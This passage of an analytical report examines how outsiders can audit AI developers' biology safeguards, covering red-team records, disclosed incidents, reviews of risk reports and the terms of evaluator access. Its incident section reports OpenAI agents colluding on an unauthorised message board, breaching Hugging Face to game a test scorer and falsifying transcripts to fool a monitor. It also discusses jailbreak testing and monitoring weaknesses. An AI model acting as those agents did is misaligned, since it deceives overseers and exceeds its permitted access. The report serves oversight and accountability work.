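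They also warn that their model is a toy with highly uncertain inputs, that some of its assumptions are false, and that the case is hard to make where a few requests can cause serious harm. This last limit is a problem for agents because an agent can do a week of work in response to one request, so an attacker may have to get past the guard much less often. OpenAI's safeguards for biology rest on a similar premise, that a novice would need repeated, tailored help at many steps. This seems reasonable for a chat assistant, but an auditor of an agent should ask the red team to measure time per completed task as well as time per request.

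### Records that keep a test useful

A test result is of little use a few months later unless the tester kept enough detail for someone else to interpret or repeat it:

| Record | What a later reader can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the model and guard | Whether customers still get the system that the testers attacked |
| Guard settings and type of account | Whether the result applies to ordinary users, vetted users or both |
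| Testers' skill, pay and other interests | Whether a clean result means a strong guard or a weak team |
| Hours for each tester and each request | Whether evasion costs time once or every time |
| Grading rules, with examples | Whether a vague or partly wrong answer counted as a success |
| Failed attempts, and the layer that stopped each | How much the testers tried, and what happens if one layer fails |
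| Retests, with the fixed version and new variants | Whether the fix stopped the weakness or only one wording of it |

Safeguard settings can change quickly. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked many ordinary biology questions, and an update in August 2026 cut those false blocks by about 85%, Hindustan Times reports. A red-team result from July would therefore apply to stricter classifiers than those in use in September. Only a new test could show whether the update also let more harmful requests through.

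A result for one model also doesn't carry over to smaller models in the same family. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna use the safeguards OpenAI built for the GPT-5.6 models. In a test without those outer safeguards, Astra resisted 98.2% of a fixed set of severe biology attacks, Sol 81.3% and Luna 73.0%. GovAI's report therefore recommends judging each major deployment configuration separately.

Clymer and colleagues give the most attention to the testers' incentives. They would hire contractors for proven skill, pay them a wage plus a large bonus for getting past the safeguards, and drop those who do much worse than the rest. The testers should own no shares in the developer, since a shareholder gains if the model passes. The developer also shouldn't train the model on their attacks, except through the same patching process it uses after release. Otherwise the safeguards may become good at stopping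 these testers but not other attackers.

### Failures found and failures not found

A jailbreak that the developer can reproduce is firm evidence that the tested version failed. One such case is enough to refute a claim that the safeguards block all requests of that kind, but it doesn't show how often an attacker would find the same weakness or how much the answers would help them.

A test that finds nothing is evidence only about attackers who are no more skilled or persistent than the testers. Suppose each of the four private red teams ran one adaptive campaign, which Kaur would count as a single trial. With no successes in four trials, the exact 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 53%, so the result alone can't rule out that half of all similar teams would succeed. The teams may have run many separate campaigns, which would lower the limit considerably, but OpenAI would have to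 publish the number of campaigns for readers to calculate it.

OpenAI had also used attacker models to generate this fixed set of severe biology attacks specifically to defeat its earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted only 10.3% of them and Astra resisted 98.2%, which shows that Astra withstands attacks that worked on its predecessors. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which makes the result more convincing. But people who want to misuse Astra will practise on it, which that attacker model had not done.

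In 2025, Teran asked how well ChatGPT agent's safeguards would resist jailbreaks and how quickly OpenAI would detect and stop a malicious user. The 2026 tests partly answer her first question. Answering the second requires a different test, in which an outsider stages misuse over several weeks and records how long the company takes to act.

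## Incidents: what the records showed and what they missed

A staged misuse attempt tests a safeguard against a problem that the tester already understands. A real failure is a harder test of the records, because investigators have to work out what happened from whatever the company kept. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed several failures in enough detail to show where their records were and weren't adequate.

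### Eleven months without biology classifiers

Anthropic gets some of its training data from human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. In May 2025 the company first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but the classifiers did not run on any traffic from these platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August *Risk Report*, and The Next Web described it in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

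The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nothing from the platforms reached the systems that review suspicious requests. The gap probably lasted so long because someone who saw no alerts from the platforms couldn't tell whether the contractors were behaving well or the classifiers weren't running.

Comparing the number of exchanges the models served with the number the classifiers checked would have settled the question. On these platforms, the classifiers checked none. Anthropic exempted some internal traffic on purpose, so the counts would also need to be broken down by type of user. Someone could then have asked why 50,000 outsiders had an exemption meant for internal use.

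Access control was weak there too. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concedes that many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers covered by its CB-1 threshold. It adds that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. With the classifiers off and the vetting poor, the main protection left was presumably the models' training to refuse.

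Anthropic published its first *Risk Report* in February, while the gap was open. The report did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk, so a reader could have checked every statement in it about the classifiers without learning of the gap. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

### What the review of the transcripts could rule out

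The platforms had kept the raw transcripts, and without them no review would have been possible. Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, screen every message that a person had sent during the eleven months and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, or about one for every 111,000 exchanges. Staff then read some of them:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
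|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same platforms | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found a few conversations that might be dual-use, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk.

The 62 transcripts are the strongest part of this evidence because staff read every one. The sample of 30 is much weaker. If 34 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been concerning, a random sample of 30 would still have missed all of them about 5% of the time. Finding none in the sample therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that at most 34 were concerning, or about 9%. The sample is much less useful for detecting rare cases, which are the ones that matter here. It would miss a single concerning transcript 92% of the time, and if there were five, it would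 miss all of them about 66% of the time.

These odds are worrying because Anthropic thinks an attacker could have got a job as a red-teamer. Red-teamers are supposed to ask for dangerous material, so an attacker would have looked much like their colleagues. Staff had already read 92 transcripts, and reading the other 348 from red-teaming would have taken less than four times as much work. Comparing each transcript with the task the vendor had assigned would also have helped. A contractor who kept asking about one subject after the assignment ended would deserve a closer look, even if no single conversation seemed unusual.

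Anthropic's reassurance also rests partly on most of the conversations being short. That is relevant if a novice needs long, detailed help, but 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people averages 2,660 each, and a contractor could have spread a project over many short conversations. To check for this, a reviewer would have to combine everything each contractor asked over the eleven months.

### Did anyone measure what the screener missed?

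Staff could read only what Sonnet 5 flagged, so the review's completeness depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed. The Next Web's account doesn't give that number or mention a sample of unflagged transcripts. Anthropic has measured misses by the monitors on its internal use of its own models, as the blogger Zvi describes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A second stage of filtering cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but it also discarded most of the real cases of two kinds of problem.

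A random sample of the unflagged traffic would not have helped much. If biologists read 10,000 unflagged exchanges and found nothing, up to about 40,000 harmful ones could remain among the 133 million. Mixing in harmful conversations written for the purpose and counting how many the screener flags would take less work and be more informative. If the screener flagged all of 300 planted conversations, its miss rate for that kind of conversation would probably be at most 1%.

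Even a mediocre screener would have detected widespread misuse. If it missed half of all harmful conversations, independently of one another, the chance of it missing all ten in a group would be about 0.1%. But one person's conversations tend to be similar, so a screener that misses the first may miss the rest for the same reason. The screener also judged conversations by what the contractors wrote, so it might have missed a vague question that drew a detailed answer.

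The review is therefore fairly good evidence against widespread misuse by ordinary contractors, but weak evidence against misuse by a single careful person, especially one employed as a red-teamer.

In April 2026, an outside tip alerted Anthropic to another failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that gives software access to a model, and had used models outside their assigned work. One of these models, Mythos Preview, was among the company's most capable and was exposed for about two weeks without blocking by biology classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access had been open for several weeks. A company that measures response time from the first alert would record only the 90 minutes, so a staged misuse test should measure it from the first misuse.

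### Six days with the records of the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026. The breach had nothing to do with biology, but the agents left the kinds of record that an auditor of a biology agent would use, including messages, tool calls and written reasoning. The agents were writing down what they were doing, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

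OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates frontier models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The original plan was for them to work at OpenAI's offices for two days, but they spent six days there in total, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI invited them back twice, first to answer their questions about how it had assembled the data and then to give them a more complete set of transcripts. An audit contract should include the right to return, because auditors often can't tell what is missing from a dataset until they have started to use it.

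The main records were more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. The messages showed that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, communicated on a shared board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. A log that links each agent only to the parent that started it would not have shown this contact, because the agents ran separately and found one another. To catch it, a company also has to log what agents write to any storage they share.

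The agents' written reasoning changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI first said that its agents had broken in to steal solutions to a cybersecurity test, The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, though some did want solutions to specific tasks. Written reasoning is weak evidence on its own, but here it agreed with the messages. Most of those sent in the days before the attack were about ways to fool the scorer.

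### Transcripts that the agents tried to falsify

The agents also tried to tamper with the record. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, and found a way to make it look as if they had run a different command. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the report, puts the number of affected transcripts at more than 96, or over 7% of the dataset. All the examples the researchers saw were small tests and easy to notice. The agents altered some logs they could reach, but the researchers found no sign that the agents had changed the source OpenAI used to produce the transcripts.

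The usual advice to trust an agent's tool calls over its written reasoning holds only if the agent can't influence how those calls appear in the log. In a biology laboratory, a false log entry could hide which design program an agent ran, unless someone compares the log with the program's own record.

There was far too much text for three people to read, so the researchers gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident and accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Readers discussing the report on the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, pointed to a footnote about an AI analyst that had described an agent's deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. A second AI analyst suggested that the first had overstated the problem. The researchers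 found no evidence that either analyst had done this on purpose.

Anthropic's review of the contractor transcripts has the same weakness, since a Claude model screened conversations with other Claude models. A model from a different company would be less likely to share the blind spots of the model it is checking, but using one would mean giving a competitor's model the developer's most sensitive text. An auditor could instead run an open-weight model inside the developer's own systems, though it might be less capable.

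The analysis used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is within the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit. An auditor who has to pay for the computing could have access to all the logs and still be unable to examine most of them.

### What stayed closed

The investigators could not query the model behind most of the activity. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the most useful experiments. The transcripts show what the model did under one set of instructions. Someone would have to run it again to learn whether it would have behaved differently with clearer rules or a task that it was possible to complete.

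The agreement with OpenAI also limited the investigation to seven questions, as Goyal and colleagues note, and to a short period. Nearly all the transcripts date from 7 to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, but both were out of scope. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its internal investigation were also out of scope. METR had called for investigations of serious incidents to examine how the agents' motives arose from their training. This investigation could establish what the motives appeared to be, but not how they arose.

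OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general terms of the work. The researchers' private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and the researchers paraphrased some others. The public report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This statement is useful because readers can't judge for themselves whether a deletion matters.

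One LessWrong commenter argues that the report can't count as independent, because OpenAI controlled the redactions and could decline to invite the researchers again. METR took no payment apart from the credits. The researchers stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

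Other commenters make the stronger criticism that the investigation's scope was too narrow. There is little reason to doubt its findings about what the agents did that week, because they rest on over a thousand unredacted transcripts from OpenAI. But the researchers did not examine enough to support claims about OpenAI's safeguards before or after the incident, such as a claim that its monitoring now works.

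### Accounts suspected of weapons-related biology

The third disclosure concerns customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Biological misuse is one of its seven areas of harm. In one case, someone asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. Anthropic had blocked the scientists involved in the biology cases. CBS News described their work as possible biological weapons development.

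That caution is justified because usage records show what someone asked and how the model answered, but not what the person meant to do with the answer. A stated purpose doesn't help much, since a dishonest researcher can claim to be working on a vaccine.

Intent is harder to judge from usage records in biology than it was in the cybersecurity cases in the same publication. In those cases, one group used Claude to break into organisations and copy victims' mailboxes, and others stole payment-card records and demanded ransoms. The usage records identified the victims and contained the stolen data, so an innocent explanation was hardly possible. In biology, any harm would come later, in a laboratory that the developer can't see. Others hold most of the records that could settle intent: the laboratory's approvals and notebooks, its orders for materials, and colleagues' accounts. Anthropic shared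 intelligence with the authorities where it thought this appropriate, and they are better placed to obtain such records.

To suspend an account, a developer needs to show only that the requests broke its policy or carried too much risk, not that the customer intended harm. An outsider could check this from the case file, which should contain the full requests and answers, the policy in force at the time, the alert that started the review, the reviewer's reasons for rejecting innocent explanations, and any appeal. An auditor who read a sample of these files, including cases the company closed without action, could judge whether staff applied the policy consistently but couldn't tell which customers were planning a weapon.

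The pattern of requests matters more than any one request, but the developer may already have deleted the customer's earlier, unflagged requests. Those requests might have made the project look more sinister or shown that it was routine.

None of the biology cases involved Anthropic's most capable models. This may be because the safeguards on those models discourage misuse, but Fable passes most biology requests to Opus 4.8, so a case that began on Fable might be recorded as misuse of Opus. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and new, and warns that they are not typical, so they can't show how often such misuse occurs or what share of it the company catches.

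### Failures that nobody has found

Case reports include only failures that someone found and chose to disclose, and finding them often depended on luck or outside pressure. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office, the earliest incident went undetected for about three months, and Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

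Even that review was incomplete. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, and had scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, which had occurred in January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. The problem this time was the choice of what to scan, which a better screener would not have fixed.

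Auditors can sometimes estimate how many incidents remain unfound by comparing two separate searches. Suppose one search finds ten incidents, the other finds eight, and four appear in both. The second search found four of the first search's ten, so it seems to catch about 40% of incidents. If its eight finds are 40% of the total, there are about 20 incidents. The two searches together found 14, so about six remain. The method assumes that the searches miss incidents independently. Two searches by similar models would probably miss some of the same incidents, and the estimate would then be too low.

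Public records also omit incidents that developers don't disclose. The Hugging Face breach did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, according to Goyal and colleagues, because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Anthropic says it disclosed the classifier gap partly so that other developers would look for the same fault, and that finding the gap made it think similar problems were more likely. The Next Web knew of no rival that had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Those companies may have no such gap, may not have looked for one, or may have found one and not disclosed it. An auditor who ranked developers by their number of disclosed incidents would therefore risk penalising the ones that search hardest.

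## Outside reviews of developers' risk reports

A developer with no incidents to disclose can still publish why it thinks its models are safe, and outsiders can check its reasoning. Anthropic publishes its reasoning in risk reports, which it plans to release every three to six months. A system card comes out with each new model, whereas a risk report covers the whole company, including models that only its staff use. It assesses safeguards as well as what the models can do. Several outside organisations have reviewed parts of Anthropic's reports, some with access to confidential material.

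### What Anthropic argues about biology

The February 2026 report has one chapter on known chemical and biological weapons and another on novel ones. Anthropic summarises them as follows (ASL-3 and ASL-2 are its stricter and looser sets of protections):

| | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who might misuse a model | Individuals or small groups with limited resources | Moderately resourced groups, including teams with expert backing |
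| Models assessed | Opus 4.6 (ASL-3) and Sonnet 4 (ASL-2) | Opus 4.6 |
| What the models can do | Opus 4.6 knows a great deal of biology and chemistry; Sonnet 4 is noticeably weaker | Opus 4.6 can't yet give either experts or novices enough help |
| Safeguards | For ASL-3: classifiers, fixes for jailbreaks, vetting of exempt users, protection of the weights. For ASL-2: mainly harmlessness training and channels for reporting weaknesses | Continued monitoring of capabilities |
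| Overall risk | Very low but not negligible | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The two conclusions need different evidence. For known weapons, Opus 4.6 has much of the knowledge needed, so the conclusion depends on the safeguards. Anthropic tests its classifiers through bug bounties and other red-teaming. It also searches for universal jailbreaks already in circulation, though even a thorough search wouldn't find one that a single group keeps to itself. Its assessment of Opus 4.6 concentrates on jailbreaks that work very well and can be found by anyone. A reviewer would want to know where Anthropic looked, how long such jailbreaks worked before it fixed them, and how much effort the red-teamers spent.

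The conclusion about novel weapons depends almost entirely on a judgment about what the model can't do. Anthropic lists no further safeguard in case that judgment is wrong, although Opus 4.6's classifiers would presumably stop some requests related to novel weapons. A reviewer checking the judgment would need the tests, the experts' notes and enough knowledge of biology to disagree with the experts.

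A reviewer should also ask what baseline a "low" risk is measured against. Anthropic says it considers both the risk its models add to what other companies' models already pose, and the risk if every developer had models and practices like its own. The added risk could be low just because a competitor's model is equally dangerous.

Developers can also change the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. According to The Next Web, the August report changed this to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give such attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. A reviewer who checks only whether the evidence supports that statement could reasonably agree with it. Someone outside the company should also assess whether the new threshold is a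 good one.

### Reviewing biology with and without confidential material

CNA reports that SecureBio published a pilot review of the report before August's, and that in mid-October 2026 it was reviewing the August chapter on chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio is well placed to interpret Anthropic's test results because it helped develop some of the tests. *SecureBio*, an online note about the organisation, lists a multimodal virology test and a set of longer virology tasks among those used to assess Claude Mythos Preview. But SecureBio would be judging its own work if it vouched for the tests, so someone else should check whether they measure the right thing.

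Another group of reviewers examined Anthropic's judgment of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, using only public documents. Anthropic had concluded that the model fell below its CB-2 threshold, meaning that it could not replace the rare expertise needed to design and deploy a novel weapon. The reviewers agreed that the model probably fell below the threshold, but thought the evidence would not be enough for more capable models.

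The reviewers' main concern was how much depended on a few people. Anthropic relied heavily on experts, possibly fewer than ten in all, to judge the model's ideas and advice, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Even if all three had found the model unhelpful, the exact 95% upper limit on the share of similar experts who would disagree would be about 63%. This figure is only a rough guide, because experts aren't independent random trials.

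The reviewers also questioned an automated task about RNA sequences. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had a two-hour limit on tool calls, a graphics chip and one million tokens. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. Their own figures for wages and token prices give a higher ratio, 6 to 15 times before counting the chip, because two to three hours of a specialist's time costs $300 to $750 and the tokens cost $50. Cost is a crude way to compare a person with a model, but the reviewers' worry is sound. If the model's score would have kept rising with more tokens, the test understated what a patient, well-funded group could get from the model.

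Anthropic could settle this by running the task with several token budgets and publishing the scores. A public reader can see that the comparison is missing but can't tell whether it would change the conclusion. A reviewer with confidential access can ask Anthropic for the result or ask it to run the test.

The reviewers noted that Anthropic had given outsiders a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to assess for other risks, including autonomy, but had disclosed no such assessment for chemical and biological weapons. At a minimum, they wanted an outside assessor to see all the non-public data behind the judgment, get answers to follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. They cited SecureBio's pilot review for a description of how this could work.

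SecureBio can see more than people who work from public documents, but it currently needs Anthropic's approval to publish. People who work from public documents need nobody's approval and can point out that no outsider has checked a claim, though they can't check it themselves.

### Criticising an argument and building one

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports concern sabotage by AI models and the automation of research. They don't cover biology, but they show in some detail how an outsider can test a developer's argument.

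The first review covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues describe the report as practice for obligations the company might later have. Anthropic released it with an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For its review, METR received the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample test data and internal evidence behind an earlier ruling on Opus 4's autonomy from Anthropic.

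METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that the report's argument seemed to depend on, and followed up in writing and in calls with staff. For example, it asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. For each major claim, it then rated whether the information was adequate and the analysis rigorous, and said whether it agreed. It found no problem serious enough to overturn a main conclusion, and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

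Some of the smaller disagreements would also matter in biology. Anthropic had treated the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks as a sign that it couldn't carry out complex plans reliably. METR considered this very weak evidence, because a model can be capable and still easy to manipulate. A model that is easy to jailbreak may still know a good deal of virology.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. The fixes improved the report, but readers saw only the corrected version, so they couldn't judge how well Anthropic's own process had worked before METR's review. For a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February and March versions, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed. A biology reviewer should do the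 same, because a developer's first draft is good evidence of what it would have published without a reviewer.

In May, METR (2026) was much more critical of the February risk report's section on automated research. Anthropic had argued that the risk was very low, partly based on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the broad questions and the way the survey framed them. It found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's argument also overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

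If METR had relied only on the report, it would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that anyone had used the model to automate a whole field.

A critic of a risk report checks whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion, whereas someone building their own assessment gathers whatever evidence helps to estimate the risk. Criticism is quicker and needs less access, but a critic can find a bad argument for a true conclusion, or approve a good argument that leaves something out. The February report, for example, left out the contractor platforms, which a reviewer could have found only by asking for a list of all traffic and the safeguards on each part of it.

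Other work by METR also involved more than reading documents. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes two exercises in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking a developer's internal monitoring of agents, at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October. In both, the outsiders found new vulnerabilities that a reviewer with only the developer's description of the monitoring could easily have missed.

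METR piloted its own assessment across several companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies had no right to approve publication, but any of them could withdraw silently before agreeing to let METR include its non-public information. METR states that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. Allowing silent withdrawal is a serious weakness because the companies with the worst evidence have the strongest reason to leave, and readers would never learn that they had taken part.

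### The November assessment and its redactions

On 5 November 2026 METR published a review of the August report's section on automated research, along with its own assessment of the subject. The assessment drew on about 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and on interviews with employees. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of this to AI.

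METR's May review had mainly found that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. The extra work allowed METR to dispute where Anthropic stood relative to its early-warning threshold. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold.

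Readers can check very little of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions, and it describes the important redactions in a table or in the text.

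Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give competitors a roadmap, which would increase the risk METR was studying. His argument is plausible, but it also suits Anthropic commercially, and the public can't tell whether a given deletion was made to limit that risk or to protect the company's business.

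METR's 2025 review offers a more systematic way to judge redactions. Anthropic asked METR to consider how much the company had removed, whether its stated reasons were good, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any deletion affected METR's disagreements with the report. METR found the redactions reasonable but asked Anthropic to summarise one deleted passage about differences between models, which Anthropic did.

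In biology, the same tests would justify removing a working jailbreak or an expert's description of a dangerous method. They would rarely justify removing the number of experts, the hours they worked or the number of attempts, because an attacker would learn almost nothing from these figures.

### Three tiers of access

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun work with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic uses such embedded evaluators because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, and some of that material would help malicious actors or competitors. It wants outsiders to see the material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

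CNA's report, which comes from Reuters, describes the three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can publicly challenge the redactions | – |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

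Anthropic gives six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. It can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or its practices, though it can require narrowly defined redactions. It doesn't give them access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

Excluding customer data would leave a serious gap in a biology audit. The log of what a guard allowed and blocked consists largely of customers' requests, so even a third-tier evaluator presumably couldn't replay the guard's decisions on real traffic. She could inspect the guard, run tests and read internal discussions, but couldn't count the harmful requests that customers got past it. Anthropic could narrow the gap by letting her run the replay inside its systems.

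For now, the biology review also has weaker terms. SecureBio's investigation is narrow, and SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish its findings on the biology chapter, including critical ones. METR could publish comparable findings about sabotage without asking. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the current review.

A company with a right of veto may not use it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic block publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the review's conclusions did not change during the approval process. This is to Anthropic's credit, but it doesn't show how often companies use such rights, because a vetoed review would leave no public trace.

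### Who decides what gets published

The terms were still in dispute shortly before Anthropic's announcement. Reuters reported that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. In The Indian Express's version of the report, two people familiar with the talks said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. In September, Anthropic's chief executive had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence".

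Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

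Anthropic's answer fits METR's terms better than it fits SecureBio's. SecureBio still needed approval, although it had already helped develop tests that Anthropic used and had published a pilot review. CNA reports that Anthropic considers its partnerships with organizations other than METR to be at an early stage, which may explain the difference.

The companies have good reason to want some control, because an evaluator who works inside one company and later inside another could carry valuable information between them, even unintentionally. According to The Indian Express, the measures under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators and barring an evaluator from working inside two companies at once. The bar on working inside two companies seems a small restriction to accept in return for close access. Having employees observe could harm an audit, because staff are less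 likely to speak openly about a neglected safeguard while a colleague is listening.

Attackers can also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for accessing public models, and later systematically probed METR's infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator of biology safeguards might hold working jailbreaks and detailed harmful answers, so a similar theft could be much more dangerous.

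METR's rules show how an evaluator can limit this risk. In a February 2026 account of its practices, METR describes six levels of confidentiality, codenames for unreleased models, and controls that let only the researchers on a project see a model's answers. Staff are not supposed to comment on a developer based on non-public information. These rules protect the developer's secrets, but they also make the official report more important, because if a company can remove a finding from the report, the evaluator's staff have no informal way to tell the public.

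The argument for independence starts from the power companies have over their evaluators, whom they choose and can decline to invite again. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in return for privileged access, whether or not anyone says so. An evaluator can therefore soften a report without being told to.

Refusing payment only partly protects a reviewer's independence. METR relies on donations and takes no fee for its evaluations, but Scripps News notes that companies have given it model access and tokens, which it also uses for research and engineering. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can probably withstand the loss of a developer's goodwill better than a small biosecurity group could, but it would still lose the access it needs to do its work.

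METR proposed its own conditions on 14 October: private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. More than 200 researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter that also calls for evaluators to control their findings and for protection against retaliation.

The companies' reasons for confidentiality justify removing particular facts from a report, but not letting the companies approve its conclusions. A statement such as "the safeguards did not meet the stated standard" reveals no trade secrets or biological information. If the supporting evidence has to stay secret, a second evaluator or a government body such as AISI could read the full report and state publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

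Someone other than the company's management could also commission the review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the company's board, can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports. The Trust had not done so when The Next Web wrote about the August report.

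## What developers publish and what the law requires them to keep

Few outsiders will get the access that METR or SecureBio has. The rest depend on what developers publish, and even an auditor with full access can read only what the developer has kept. Publication used to be almost entirely voluntary, but new laws in Europe and several American states now require certain documents, and a few of these laws set how long companies must keep them.

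### Biology tests in system cards

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, covers the biology tests that eight developers had reported by June 2025. It separates benchmarks (fixed questions with automatically graded answers) from other tests, such as red-teaming and trials with human participants. Benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

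A high share doesn't mean thorough testing. Anthropic reported ten biology tests for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg considered Google DeepMind's testing less comprehensive than either company's. To Ho and Berg's knowledge, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk.

The share matters because Ho and Berg could interpret only the benchmark results. A reader can usually look at some of a benchmark's questions and judge what a score means. For most of the other tests, the system cards gave too little detail to tell what the developer had measured.

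Anthropic ran a trial to measure how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set one of its thresholds for significant additional risk at five times that baseline, which would be 125%. Scores above 100% may have been possible, but Anthropic published neither the range of possible scores nor the grading rubric. Publishing the range would not reveal hazardous information, though publishing the rubric might.

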